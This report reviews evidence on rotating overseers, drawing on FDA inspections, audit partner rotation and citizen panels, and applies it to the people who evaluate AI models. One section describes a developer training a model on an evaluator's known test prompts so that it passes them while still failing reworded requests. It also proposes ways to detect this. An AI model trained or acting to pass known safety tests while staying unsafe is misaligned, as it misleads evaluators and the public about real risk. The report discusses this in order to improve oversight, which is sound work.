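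The data cover 4,767 inspections, 2,863 recalls and 2,244 plants from 2000 to 2006. Compared with the period after an investigator's first visit to a plant, the *hazard* of a recall (the rate at which recalls occur at any given moment) was 21% higher after the same person's second visit and 57% higher after the third. If a plant had a 10% chance of a recall over some period after a first visit, the chance would be about 12% after a second visit and 15% after a third.

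Inspections also became less informative. The FDA grades each inspection by whether the plant needs to take no action, should take voluntary action or faces official action. When the investigator was new to the plant, a good grade was associated with a 31% lower risk of a recall than a poor one. From the same investigator's second visit on, the grade no longer predicted recalls.

However, the investigators did not become obviously more lenient. According to the online appendix to *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, the number of times an investigator had visited a plant made no detectable difference to her chance of giving it the worst grade. Someone who studied only how often investigators gave that grade would have concluded that familiarity did no harm.

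Siemsen suggests that plant managers relax their standards once they know the investigator. This would be a form of targeted compliance, although an investigator who had stopped looking carefully would make it easier. The FDA may also have sent the same investigators back to plants that were already in trouble. The appendix provides some evidence against this, because a plant's previous grade did not predict whether its investigator had been there before. Plants that made the riskiest devices did see familiar investigators more often. The analysis adjusts for device type, but because investigators were not randomly assigned, it cannot rule out every such difference. The figure for third visits is less certain than the figure for second visits, since the data contain only 171 third visits but 1,285 second visits.

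A result in the appendix matters more for the design of oversight than the headline figures. In 73% of repeat visits, the investigator had also done the plant's previous inspection, and each additional visit of this kind was associated with a recall risk about 22% higher. In the other 27%, somebody else had inspected the plant in between, and each such return was associated with a risk about 40% lower. The higher risk came with uninterrupted visits, so knowing a plant did not seem harmful in itself. An investigator who returned after a colleague's inspection may have combined knowledge of the plant with a fresh look. This evidence is promising but not firm, because there were only 423 such visits and assignment was not random.

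Ball and colleagues proposed that the FDA either never send the same investigator to a plant twice or merely avoid sending her twice in a row. INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017), a release from the journal's publisher, estimates that rotation would prevent about 100 recalls a year, or 20%, for $800,000 in additional travel, which is $8,000 per recall avoided. The estimate assumes that familiarity causes the recalls, and the stated cost excludes the time new investigators need to understand a plant. Ball considered a complete ban on return visits more effective, but the lower risk after interrupted visits would favour the milder rule. The milder rule would also suit AI better, because a ban on return visits would soon exhaust the small pool of evaluators.

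### When experience made overseers tougher

Not every study finds that time makes overseers milder. An early draft of *Exploring the Information Asymmetry Gap*, by Macher, Mayo and Nickerson, examined 14,162 FDA inspections of drug plants between 1990 and 2003. An investigator who had done ten inspections in the past year was 20 percentage points more likely to call for official action than one who had done five. Inspections from the year before that generally had no such effect, which is consistent with investigators forgetting what they do not practise. Because the count includes inspections of any plant, this is evidence about practice and not about familiarity with one site.

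Even that evidence is disputed. The published version, *Regulator Heterogeneity and Endogenous Efforts to Close the Information Asymmetry Gap* (Macher, Mayo and Nickerson, 2011), concludes that investigators differ considerably and that training and experience explain part of the difference. Short and colleagues cite this version as showing that experienced inspectors are less strict, the opposite of the draft's main result on experience.

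Training did not always make the drug investigators stricter either. In the draft, those who had taken a course on sterilization were more likely to call for official action, while those who had taken one on active ingredients were less likely to. A trained investigator may recognise that something unusual is harmless, so a fall in reported problems can come from better judgment. This is another reason to prefer outcomes such as recalls as a measure.

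The draft also describes a drawback of rotation that the other studies omit. The FDA tried to vary which investigators visited a plant, partly to prevent capture, but the investigators differed greatly in strictness. Manufacturers and investigators told the researchers that plants therefore avoided improving their production methods. A plant could tell a new investigator that the last one had approved its existing process, but it had no such defence for a new process. An AI developer that faced a different evaluator each year might likewise hesitate to replace a safety measure that an earlier evaluator had accepted, even with a better one. Shared standards among evaluators would reduce the problem.

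The strongest contrary case concerns electricity prices. Fremeth and Holburn (2010), in *Information Asymmetries and Regulatory Decision Costs*, studied the state commissions that set the rates of privately owned US utilities. Between 1980 and 2000 the commissions approved 947 rate increases and ordered 218 decreases. Commissions whose members had served longer were more likely to cut rates and less likely to grant the increases utilities requested. Larger staffs had a similar effect.

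Fremeth and Holburn attribute this to the burden of proof. A commission has to support its decisions with evidence, or a court may overturn them. The utility knows its own costs and can easily document a request, while a new commissioner who doubts the figures has to spend time and money to show what is wrong with them. After some years in office, she knows how the company works and where its claims tend to be weak, so she needs less time and money to justify a refusal.

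These commissioners dealt with the same companies year after year, so they had the kind of familiarity that was associated with fewer reported violations elsewhere. Familiarity does not always have this effect on government overseers. Short and colleagues cite work by Muehlenbachs, Staubli and Cohen in which ongoing relationships between inspectors and firms led to milder penalties. The utility commissioners had to weigh a company's argument in public hearings, often with consumer groups present, whereas an inspector works largely alone and has to notice physical faults. AI evaluators do both kinds of work. Long service might help an evaluator who has to challenge a developer's written case that its model is safe, but hinder one who reads the same kind of test output every few months.

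### One bank, two supervisors

Apparent effects of familiarity can also come from differences between institutions. In 2014 Agarwal and colleagues compared the ratings that federal and state supervisors gave to the same US banks. The two take turns on a schedule fixed by law, so neither can choose to examine a bank when it is doing especially well or badly. Federal supervisors lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state supervisors, who partly offset this by raising ratings more often.

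The difference between the two kinds of supervisor comes from their institutions' design and incentives. It is not evidence about tenure, because both kinds return to the bank repeatedly. But a researcher who saw only that ratings fell when a new team arrived might attribute the drop to the team's fresh perspective, when the cause was that a stricter agency had taken over. Studies of rotation therefore need to compare new and returning overseers from the same institution. The banking evidence also shows that alternating between overseers does not guarantee a consistent standard. If two AI testing bodies took turns and one was known to be more lenient, a developer could schedule its riskiest release for that body's turn.

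### A model trained for its usual evaluator

In AI, targeted compliance would mean a developer tuning its next model to the tests its regular evaluator is known to use, either on purpose or because its engineers treat last year's findings as a list of things to fix. This could be a bigger problem than targeted compliance seems to have been in Florida. A restaurant that cleans its bathrooms to please an inspector still has clean bathrooms, but a model trained to refuse 500 known requests for dangerous information might still answer many of them when they are reworded.

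Suppose last year's model gave dangerous answers to 10% of the evaluator's test requests and the same share of similar requests she had not used. After targeted training, the new model might fail on 2% of the first set and 9% of the second. The returning evaluator would report 2%, while a newcomer who wrote her own requests would report about 9%, even if both worked equally hard. Someone studying inspection records could easily mistake this difference for a loss of attention by the returning evaluator.

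The remedy depends on the cause. If the developer has trained the model for the old tests, a new evaluator who ran them would also report 2%, so replacing the evaluator would not help. The returning evaluator could fix the problem herself by writing new tests and keeping them secret from the developer. To identify the cause, an oversight body could have its regular evaluator and a newcomer each run both the old tests and a new set on the same version of a model. If both found more failures with the new set, the developer had probably trained for the old one. If the newcomer noticed failures in the old tests that the regular evaluator had passed over, the regular evaluator's inattention or leniency would be the more likely cause.

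Incidents after release could be used to check an evaluator's results, as recalls are for medical devices, if somebody records which version of the model was involved. If models that did well on the regular evaluator's tests no longer had fewer incidents, her tests would have lost much of their value, even if her reports were as critical as ever.

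## Rotation rules in financial auditing

Many countries limit by law how long the same auditor can check a company's accounts, whereas inspection agencies mostly decide for themselves whether to send the same person back to a site. A company listed on a stock exchange has to publish yearly accounts and pay an outside firm to check them. One partner of the audit firm leads the work, a second reviews it, and managers and junior staff do most of the checking. *Partner rotation* requires the lead partner to hand the client to a colleague after a set number of years. *Firm rotation* requires the company to hire a different audit firm.

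Changing only the partner preserves more institutional memory than changing the firm, because the firm's files, its methods and most of the team remain. A new firm has to learn about the client almost from the beginning. Lennox (2014), in *Auditor tenure and rotation*, expects a fresher view when the whole team changes, and points out that replacing one partner does nothing about friendships between the client and the rest of the team. Both rules limit how long an auditor can expect to earn fees from one client, which in theory makes her less reluctant to report a fault.

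### Rules that came and went

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants introduced partner rotation in the 1970s, with a limit of seven years. After the collapse of the energy company Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 cut the limit to five years, and the partner must then stay away from the client for another five. The Act also ordered a study of firm rotation, and in 2003 the General Accounting Office concluded that rotating firms might not be the most efficient way to improve audits, given the cost and the knowledge that would be lost.

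The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects US audit firms, reopened the question of whether to require firm rotation in 2011. It received 684 comment letters, most of them opposed, according to Florio's *A structured literature review of empirical research on mandatory auditor rotation* (2024). In 2013 the House of Representatives passed a bill to forbid the PCAOB from requiring rotation. The House vote alone did not bind the PCAOB, but the board dropped the project in early 2014.

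Other governments have adopted firm rotation, and several of them later changed their minds.

| Place | Firm rotation rule | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | Every nine years, from 1975 | Kept, with partner rotation added in 2006 |
| Canada | Every two years, for banks | Dropped in 1991 |
| Spain | Every nine years, enacted in 1988 | Dropped in 1995 before it had taken effect |
| Austria | Every six years, enacted in 2001 | Dropped in 2004 |
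| Singapore | Every five years, for local banks, from 2002 | Suspended in 2008 |
| South Korea | Every seven years, in effect from 2006 | Dropped in 2009 or 2010 (accounts differ) |
| European Union | Every ten years, from June 2016 | Applies again in Spain and Austria |

These reversals are weak evidence that rotation failed. A Spanish official explained Spain's reversal by saying that competition among audit firms had increased and that companies spent too much training new auditors, but did not mention audit quality. Singapore cited the cost of changing auditors during the financial crisis. Lennox finds this strange, because most failed audits come to light when companies fail, and notes that Singapore's "temporary" suspension was still in place in 2012.

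The European Commission argued in 2010 that keeping one audit firm for decades seemed incompatible with independence, even if the partners changed. It first proposed a limit of six years, as Horton, Livne and Pettinicchio (2020) recount in *Empirical Evidence on Audit Quality under a Dual Mandatory Auditor Rotation Rule*. The final regulation set the limit at ten years, which member states may extend to as many as 20 if the company puts the audit out to public tender, or 24 if two firms audit it jointly. Lead partners must leave the audit after at most seven years. Firms that had already audited a client for 11 to 19 years when the regulation came into force in 2014 could keep it until 2023, so the reform's effects are still recent.

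Australia has relied on partner rotation since 2004. In 2020 a parliamentary committee recommended that companies put their audit out to tender every ten years or explain why they had not. The time a partner must stay away from a former client rose from two years to three in 2019, and to five from the end of 2023. Research on rotation has reached no consensus and has had little influence on this trend towards stricter rules.

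### How researchers judge an audit

Researchers cannot directly observe how many errors an auditor missed, so they rely on indirect measures. The most common is *accruals*, the part of a company's profit that it has recorded but not yet received or paid in cash. For example, a company that delivers goods worth €100 in December counts the sale in that year's profit, even if the customer pays in March. Managers must estimate how many customers will never pay, and they can inflate profits by being too optimistic. Unusually large accruals may therefore mean that the auditor failed to correct overstated profits, but a fast-growing company can also have large accruals even if its accounts are accurate.

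A *restatement* is a correction to accounts that a company has already published. Suppose a company overstates its profit in 2010, and a new audit partner discovers the error in 2011. The error suggests that the old partner did a poor audit, while its discovery suggests that the new partner did a good one. Researchers who count restatements by the year of the error can therefore reach the opposite conclusion from those who count them by the year of the announcement. Neither count includes errors that nobody discovers.

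Inspectors from the PCAOB or the audit firm can also examine an audit and judge whether the evidence supports its conclusion. This is the most direct of these measures, but it covers only a small share of audits. The PCAOB selects audits partly using data from the audit firms, so the ones it inspects may not be typical.

### Partner rotation in the United States

The largest US study of partner rotation uses confidential PCAOB data, because American companies did not have to disclose lead partners' names until 2017. *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2017) examines 17,903 yearly audits of 3,333 companies by six large audit firms between 2008 and 2014. These companies made up about 85% of US stock market value. The data include 3,852 changes of lead partner within the same audit firm and 431 changes of firm.

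The main analysis compares each company with itself in other years, as the factory study did, and adjusts for the company's size, debts, profits and similar features. For the three measures available for only some audits, it compares audits by the same firm in the same year.

| Measure | Average | Change with each extra year of partner tenure |
|---|---|---|
| Accruals, as a share of total assets | 8.0% | 0.02 percentage points lower, not significant |
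| Accounts that the company later corrected | 17.2% | 0.1 points lower, not significant |
| Announcements of corrections to earlier accounts | 5.9% | 0.5 points lower, significant |
| Weak financial controls flagged by the auditor, among accounts later corrected | 10.2% | 0.3 points lower, not significant |
| Faults found by the PCAOB, among audits it inspected | 34.2% | 0.6 points higher, not significant |
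| Faults found by the audit firm, among audits it inspected | 26.1% | 0.1 points higher, not significant |

Only restatement announcements changed clearly. They were more frequent in the first two years after a rotation, as would be expected from a fresh look at old accounts. On the other measures, audits in a partner's fifth year looked about as good as those in the first.

Gipper and colleagues argue that their study was sensitive enough to find an effect, since it could have detected a yearly change in accruals as small as 0.07% of a company's assets. This is convincing for accruals but less so for inspections, because the PCAOB had inspected only 1,560 of the audits. The reported figures are compatible with a rise in faults of about 9 percentage points between a partner's first and fifth years, which would be a serious decline in audit quality. Major faults found by the audit firms' own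 inspectors rose by 0.8 points a year from an average of 8.8%, but this was only borderline significant. The researchers hesitate to treat it as evidence of decline because their other measures do not show one.

Selection also affected which lead partners reached their fifth year. About 38% of partner changes within a firm happened before the limit. Some followed retirements, promotions or moves, but unexplained early changes were more likely when the company had restated its accounts or the PCAOB had found a fault with the audit. Partners with weak audits may therefore have left early, which would make those who stayed look better than partners in general. This is the reverse of the problem that arises when companies choose to keep lenient inspectors. Companies can also have partners removed for being too strict, and the study cites Arthur Andersen's removal of Carl Bass from the Enron audit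 as an example.

Above all, the study can't show what happens after five years. Gipper and colleagues say their results do not establish that five years is the best limit, since a longer one might work equally well and cost less. Australia had no limit before 2004, and *Do Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure Influence Accruals Quality* (Biswas, Carey and Fu, 2025) cites research from that period in which audits got worse once a partner had served more than seven years. Carey and Simnett found this decline specifically among clients of smaller audit firms. A five-year limit may therefore prevent a problem that would otherwise appear later, at least outside the largest firms.

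### The cost of a new partner

Rotation had a clearer effect on audit work than on audit quality. The next table compares the first and last years of a partner's term with the third year.

| | First year | Fifth year |
|---|---|---|
| Hours worked by the whole team | 2.3% more | No clear difference |
| Hours worked by the lead partner | 3% more | 15% fewer |
| Hours worked by all partners together | 3% more | 2.5% more, weak evidence |
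| Fee, allowing for the hours worked | 1.4% lower | No clear difference |

For a typical audit of 6,530 hours and a fee of $1.35 million, a new partner meant about 150 extra hours and a $19,000 lower fee. Fees fell mainly in cities where audit firms competed strongly. A new partner may find it harder to ask for a higher fee, and the client may use the change to negotiate.

The 15% drop in the lead partner's hours by the fifth year could mean that she knew the client well enough to work faster, or that she had stopped looking as carefully. Measures of quality didn't clearly deteriorate, which fits the first explanation better. Partners with less experience as partners also changed their hours more, putting in about 5% more time in the first year and 18% less in the fifth, as one would expect if they had more to learn.

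### Shadowing

A large client often gets to know its next lead partner before the old one leaves. In *shadowing*, the incoming partner takes part in the audit alongside the outgoing one but is not yet in charge. Dodgson and colleagues interviewed 20 US audit partners and found the practice at five of the largest firms, according to Biswas and colleagues. The incoming partner joined as a "relationship partner" who made no decisions, and could do so up to two years before the handover.

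Gipper and colleagues found signs of shadowing in partners' hours. At larger clients, the total time of all partners was about 4% higher in the outgoing lead partner's last year than in the third, even though the lead partner worked fewer hours. The new lead partner's hours did not clearly rise in the first year. At smaller clients, total partner time did not clearly rise before the handover, and the new lead partner's hours were about 6% higher in the first year. This evidence is indirect because the data on all partners' hours end in 2011 and the data on lead partners' hours begin in 2012. The outgoing lead partner's hours also fell by about the same proportion at smaller clients, so that fall alone does not show shadowing.

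Shadowing passes on knowledge that is hard to record, such as which of the client's managers gives reliable answers. It may also pass on the outgoing partner's blind spots. The published version of the US study, *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, concludes that audit firms make costly efforts to limit disruption. These efforts may be one reason the average rotation produced so little sign of a fresh look.

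An AI testing body could use the same method by having the next lead evaluator sit in on her predecessor's last assessment. To keep her view fresh, she could write her own list of risks to test before reading her predecessor's. None of these studies tested that variation. Shadowing also does not help when an evaluator resigns and leaves within weeks.

### New teams and new firms

Signs of a fresh look were stronger when more of the audit team changed. In about 16% of the yearly audits in the US study, a new lead partner started at the same time as a new review partner or senior manager. In these teams' first year, clients were about 2 percentage points more likely to announce a correction to old accounts than clients whose new lead partner joined an existing team. Among companies that later had to correct that year's accounts, the new teams were 4 percentage points more likely to have warned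 of weak financial controls.

But the accounts that the new team had just approved were also about 2 percentage points more likely to need correction later. A new team may recognise its predecessors' errors but miss others because it doesn't yet know the company. Once the researchers accounted for new teams, the link between the lead partner's tenure and announced restatements was no longer significant. The fresh-look effect in the main results therefore seems to have come mostly from changing several people rather than the lead partner alone.

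Changing the audit firm had larger effects of the same kind. In the first year, the new firm charged about 14% less than is usual at that point in a partner's term and worked 10% more hours, though both differences shrank over the next four years. It was about 16 percentage points more likely to flag weak controls when the accounts later proved wrong, but the PCAOB was also about 11 percentage points more likely to find fault with its audit. None of these changes was compulsory. A company may change firms because it is in trouble or has quarrelled with its auditor, and either could affect the results.

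Biswas and colleagues found a similar early weakness in 25,756 yearly audits of Australian companies from 2004 to 2023. The quality of accruals did not change after a change of partner within the same firm, either immediately or over the following years. After a change of firm, accrual quality was lower in the first year than in the second to fifth. This difference was larger with smaller audit firms, smaller clients and less experienced partners. The study relied on accruals because Australia has no usable data on restatements or weak controls, so it could not show whether new firms discovered old errors.

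### Why the studies disagree

Florio reviewed 128 studies of rotation published between 2000 and 2022. Rotation was found beneficial in 43 and harmful in 41, while 33 found no real effect and 11 reached mixed conclusions. The near tie does not mean that rotation makes no difference, because the studies examine different rules in different countries with different measures, and range from a survey of 21 people to analyses of about 87,000 yearly accounts.

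The disagreement arises partly because 52 of the 80 studies that looked only at firm rotation came from countries that had never required it. Researchers there often compared companies that had kept the same auditor for different lengths of time. In the United States, they usually found better audits with longer tenure and concluded that forced rotation would do harm. But troubled companies may change auditors more often than well-run ones, so long tenure may go with good accounts without causing them. Experiments on firm rotation did not find this harm.

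According to Florio, studies of company records in Brazil, Italy, Nigeria and Turkey, where firm rotation applied, found benefits or no effect. In South Korea and Indonesia, however, audits were worse while the rule applied and improved after its repeal. Florio's description of Italy leaves out an unfavourable result. In *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation?*, Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015) found that new firms charged 16% less and worked 17% more hours in the first year, and that the quality of audited profits was lower in the first three years than later. They concluded that the Italian evidence does not support compulsory firm rotation.

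Another Italian study drew a different lesson from a similar pattern. Italian companies appointed an audit firm for three years and could renew the appointment twice. In *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality*, Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta (2016) expected audits to be best in the last three years, when the firm could no longer hope for renewal. They found this pattern, as the title of Bocconi University's *Mandatory audit firm rotation best quality comes last term* indicates. Audits can improve with time because the auditor has learned about the client, which is an argument against rotation, or because the auditor has less to lose by being strict near the end, which is an argument for it. Neither study's comparison of early and late years can separate the two explanations, because the auditor's knowledge grows as the end of the appointment approaches.

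Evidence from China suggests that audit partners work differently when rotation is approaching. In *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?*, Lennox, Wu and Zhang used records of *audit adjustments*, the corrections that auditors had companies make to their accounts. These show what an auditor found and acted on, although a company that makes more mistakes will also have more adjustments. Adjustments were more frequent in a partner's last year before compulsory rotation and in the successor's first. The successor may have brought a fresh look, and the outgoing partner may have worked harder to avoid the embarrassment of a colleague finding what she had missed. If so, part of the benefit of rotation comes from the outgoing partner knowing that someone else will soon read the files.

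The choice of measure can reverse the comparison between partner and firm rotation. Horton and colleagues studied Italian companies between 2006 and 2012, when both rules applied. After a change of partner, their measures of questionable accounting fell by 26% to 36%, while a change of firm brought no additional improvement. They could not tell whether this made firm rotation unnecessary, because partners may have been careful knowing that another firm would eventually check their work.

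European auditors must also describe their *key audit matters*, the issues that mattered most in the audit, such as the value of an acquired business. Federsel compared these descriptions in *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations?*, using 6,103 yearly reports from 29 countries between 2018 and 2022. Whether the switch was compulsory or voluntary, the topics changed considerably with a new firm but only slightly with a new partner, and the effect was limited to the year of the switch. A new topic shows that the auditor focused on a different issue, but not that the accounts became more accurate. Some of the change may also reflect differences in how audit firms choose and describe topics.

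The effect of rotation also depends on local conditions. *Mandatory audit partner rotation, audit market concentration, and audit quality* (Bandyopadhyay, Chen and Yu, 2014) found that the audits of 273 Chinese companies improved in the three years after a partner rotation. The improvement was greatest in provinces where many audit firms competed and legal institutions were weak. Audits did not improve where a few large firms dominated the market or where legal institutions were stronger. This could help to explain the US results, since rotation may add little when other checks are strong, and American auditors already face inspections, lawsuits and investors who study the accounts closely.

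Another Chinese study, *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation*, reports that partners who returned after a break tended to treat former clients more favourably than other partners did. Among medical device plants, by contrast, the risk of a recall was lower when an investigator returned after a colleague's inspection. Incentives may explain the difference. The investigator works for the government, but an audit partner's firm earns fees from the client, so a partner may return from a break more attentive and still have a reason to be lenient.

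### From company accounts to AI models

Companies seldom change their kind of business within a year, and accounting standards change slowly, so much of what an auditor learns in one year remains useful in the next. Even so, US audit partners in a study cited by Biswas and colleagues believed they needed up to three years to understand a new client fully. Much of what an AI evaluator knows about a model may become outdated at its next release, even if she stays in the job. The auditing studies therefore probably overstate the drawbacks of replacing people who test models. They may be a better guide to the drawbacks of replacing people who deal with the developer's managers, since knowledge of the company lasts longer.

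Limits measured in years may also have a different effect in AI. An audit partner with a five-year term normally completes five yearly audits. If a developer released a major model every eight weeks, the interval between two of OpenAI's models in 2026, an evaluator who examined each one would complete about 30 assessments in the same time. A five-year limit would be far too long if overfamiliarity comes from repeating the work, but it might be reasonable if overfamiliarity comes from friendships with the developer's staff. The auditing studies do not separate these two causes, because the number of audits a partner completes rises with the years served.

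Changing audit firms is also easier when they all apply the same standards. A new AI auditor who preferred a different measure, such as Cohen's d instead of euros, could make a model seem better or worse when only the method had changed. To prevent this, an oversight body could have the new auditor repeat some of the previous auditor's tests on the new model before adding her own. She would need the old prompts and settings, so rotating AI audit firms would depend on rules about handing over files.

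The companies in the US study could choose among six large audit firms, while AI developers have far fewer qualified auditors. The Chinese finding that rotation brought no gain in concentrated markets suggests that it might not help in AI either, although that finding concerns changes of partner. But AI auditors face much weaker outside checks than American accountants do. New York, for example, neither keeps a list of approved bias auditors nor inspects their work. Rotation might therefore help more in AI than it did in the United States, and the American results do not show that long tenure would be safe for AI auditors.

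The evidence supports changing the lead evaluator every few years more clearly than changing the whole organisation. In the US study, audits with a new lead partner took about 2% more hours and were not measurably worse. Changing several people together was more likely to expose old errors, but a new team also seemed more likely to miss current ones. An oversight body could occasionally replace a whole team, keeping one member of the old team available for questions and having an outside reviewer check the new team's first assessment.

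To learn whether this worked, the body would need an equivalent of restatement records. Whenever an earlier assessment turned out to be wrong, the body could record which team had made the error, which team had found it, and which version of the model each had tested. The version matters because the earlier team could not have caught a failure that a later update introduced.

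## Citizen panels, one-off and permanent

Term limits protect an auditor's independence from the client. Citizen panels have another reason to change their members. Organisers choose them because they resemble the public, and years of service could make them less like it. An auditor, by contrast, is supposed to know more than the public.

### How a panel works

Belgium's foreign ministry commissioned a citizens' panel on AI in 2024, while the country held the presidency of the Council of the European Union. Missions Publiques and two other firms recruited the members by sending letters to 16,200 randomly drawn addresses (Missions Publiques, 2024, *A citizens' view of artificial intelligence within the EU*). About 7%, or 1,170 people, offered to take part, and the firms chose 60 who roughly matched their targets for region, language, age, sex and social background. This second step, *stratification*,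 can correct an imbalance in anything the organisers know about the volunteers, but the panel still consists only of people who volunteered. El Herfi, Kies and Paulis (2025) found the same two steps in all eight European schemes they compared in *Can Citizen Participation Be Institutionalised?*, a study for Luxembourg's parliament.

The Belgian members met on three weekends between February and April. On the first weekend, they tried out 15 AI applications and questioned experts. On the second, they split into small groups to discuss subjects such as health, work and defence. On the third, they received experts' comments on their drafts and voted on each message. Each member received €320, and only three of the 60 dropped out.

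### Advice from one-off panels

The panel agreed on nine key messages. One of them, according to *Artificial intelligence discussed with wit* (2024), was that AI should help people at work without replacing them. The Press Club in Brussels reports that members also worried about deepfakes and AI's effect on the environment, and that EU policy did not address these concerns well enough. But negotiators had agreed on the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, in December 2023, two months before the panel first met.

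Belgium's foreign ministry, FPS Foreign Affairs, wrote that the panel's vision would inspire the European Commission and the Belgian government. It is hard to check whether that happened. Petit and Oleart (2026), who both observed the panel, point out in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* that the organisers had asked for broad "visions" rather than specific recommendations.

In Britain, the campaign group Connected by Data set up the small People's Panel on AI in 2023. Its members followed the government's AI Safety Summit and the AI Fringe, a series of events around it, and presented their recommendations at a technology industry conference that December. The group's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 7* (2024) reports that they then kept meeting monthly by video call, which the organisers had not planned. The organisers promised to support these meetings until the end of March 2024 and appealed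 for sponsors. The members wanted to continue, but they had no lasting budget and depended on others to invite them to speak.

Organisers still hold panels of this kind. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) contains 20 proposals from 40 people who met in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025.

The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a proposal for a standing UK assembly on AI and society. The proposal came from a one-day meeting of 99 people, many of them from government, the health service, finance and universities, so it is weak evidence of what the wider public wants. El Herfi and colleagues report better evidence from Luxembourg, though not about AI. In a population survey held alongside the country's 2022 climate assembly, 73% wanted more frequent assemblies on other subjects, and about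 4% were firmly opposed. The survey had no question about whether the same people should serve each time.

### The organisers come back

The Belgian panel's members were new, but some of the people running it had run many panels before. Petit and Oleart note that Missions Publiques, a contractor, had also organised the European Commission's 2023 panel on virtual worlds and France's climate convention. A one-off panel can therefore draw on a good deal of institutional memory held by a contractor. That experience probably helped keep dropout low, but it also gives the contractor influence over what each new group of citizens hears.

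Petit and Oleart report that the organisers thought members had been too critical of AI in the early sessions, so they changed the choice of experts for the last session to restore balance. Most of the more than 40 experts came from research, consulting and business, and none from trade unions or digital rights groups.

Members became noticeably more favourable to AI. Missions Publiques gave them the same questionnaire at the start and end, with answers on a five-point scale.

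| Statement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| I trust AI | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| The development of AI worries me | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| AI is a threat to employment | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Citizens drawn by lot can develop a vision on complex issues | 3.8 | 4.4 |

Members may have learned that some of their fears were exaggerated, or they may have heard too few critics. Without a second group that heard different experts, nobody can tell these explanations apart. Petit and Oleart conclude that the panel mainly served to legitimise existing policy. Their observations show convincingly that the organisers shaped the discussion, but not what the members would have concluded without that influence.

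A firm that organises citizen panels and wants the next commission has a reason to please the institution that awards it. Replacing the citizens each time does not change this incentive. A public authority could rotate the organising firms or have someone else choose the experts.

### Repeated consultation

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues* ask the public about AI repeatedly, but give each participant much less time, with online discussions lasting 15 to 60 minutes. The recruitment firm Prolific describes rounds of 1,000 participants from more than 70 countries, scheduled every two months in 2025. Each round builds on the one before, according to Prolific.

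It is unclear whether any of the same people take part in more than one round, which affects how to interpret a change between rounds. Suppose 50% of participants approve of some use of AI in one round and 47% in the next. With two separate random samples of 1,000, a difference of up to about 4.4 percentage points could easily be chance. If the same 1,000 people answered both times and mostly kept their views (a correlation of 0.7 between their two answers), the margin would shrink to about 2.4 points, and the 3-point fall would exceed it. But taking part before might have changed those people's views, so the result would be weaker evidence about everyone else. Both margins also assume random sampling, and a pool of online volunteers is not a random sample.

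### Permanent assemblies

In a permanent assembly, the institution continues but most of its members don't.

| Body | Size | Time served | How members change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' Council, German-speaking Belgium | 24 | 18 months | Eight every six months |
| Paris Citizens' Assembly | 100 | One year, with a possible six-month extension | A new assembly each cycle |
| Brussels climate assembly | About 100 | A few months | Different people each cycle |
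| Milan climate assembly | 90 | Six months | Regular rotation |

The German-speaking Community of Belgium (Ostbelgien) has the most developed system. In February 2019, its parliament created by decree a standing Citizens' Council, which chooses topics and follows up on recommendations, and a separate Citizens' Assembly, drawn by lot, which deliberates on each topic over three to six months. The Council's members are drawn by lot from former assembly members. They work with a Permanent Secretary, whom Carnegie UK's *Deliberative Case Study The Ostbelgien Model* (2026) describes as an employee of the parliament.

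The Council's terms are staggered. *A New Wave of Deliberative Democracy* (Chwalisz, 2019) describes how the first 24 members were to leave in groups of eight over 18 months. Since then, eight members at any time should be in their first six months, eight in their second six months and eight in their third. New members can learn from those who have served longer, but in laboratory experiments, groups that replaced only some members tended to keep an outdated division of work.

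Parliament and government must give reasons for accepting or rejecting each recommendation, and a public session reviews progress a year later. Although members' terms are staggered, under the decree's timetable only eight of the Council's 24 members would still be there after a year, and none after 18 months. The Permanent Secretary and the written record therefore have to provide much of the continuity.

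In practice, turnover has been slower. *The Ostbelgien Model* (Velghe, Bottin and colleagues, 2025) describes the Council as replacing a third of its members after each assembly. There were six assemblies in the first five years, or one about every ten months, so replacing everyone would take about two and a half years. One reason may be the supply of candidates. Under the decree the Council needs 16 new members a year, and if they all came from one 30-member assembly, more than half of its members would have to join. Velghe and colleagues say that it took time to establish a healthy circulation of members and that COVID-19 made attendance harder.

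Paris has a citizens' assembly with no small council of this kind above it. FIDE's *Paris model* describes the assembly as a central body of 100 people that can pass time-consuming tasks to other groups of citizens. Members receive €44 per half-day. The city drew its first assembly essentially from the electoral rolls, which left out 16- and 17-year-olds and residents from outside the EU. Mehr Demokratie's *Paris* reports that the city reserved five places for young people and 15 for non-EU residents from the second assembly on. The city could fix this because it expected to recruit again, whereas the organisers of a one-off panel can only report such a gap.

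The Brussels climate assembly recruits new members for each cycle, according to Democracy Technologies. Ten members from each cycle then stay on as a follow-up committee. Ministers must respond to the recommendations within three months and again within twelve, and the committee meets with the ministers twice during that time.

The regional environment agency, Brussels Environment, provides the assembly's secretariat, so much of the assembly's memory is held by a public body that works on the policies the citizens discuss. A similar assembly on AI might depend on a ministry that wants to attract AI companies. The ministry could brief members well on policy, but it should not be the only body that decides what they hear or keeps the record of what the government promised.

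Mehr Demokratie's *Permanent climate assembly in Brussels* reports that Milan's assembly gives newcomers a short training before their six-month term. The training helps them catch up without requiring anyone to stay longer.

### Follow-up, learning and dropout

All these assemblies mainly advise, so their influence depends on politicians. El Herfi and colleagues consider Ostbelgien the most successful of the eight schemes they compared. Several of its assemblies led to parliamentary resolutions and policy adjustments, for instance on health and the reception of refugees. El Herfi and colleagues credit the Council with making recommendations harder to dismiss. But Ostbelgien is a small community whose parliament chose to create the system, and its politicians might have listened more than those elsewhere even without a council.

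The Council has also developed routines beyond the written updates on follow-up that the decree provided for. Velghe and colleagues report that the Council now regularly arranges informal meetings with ministers, and that its representatives sit in on parliamentary committees to explain what the citizens meant.

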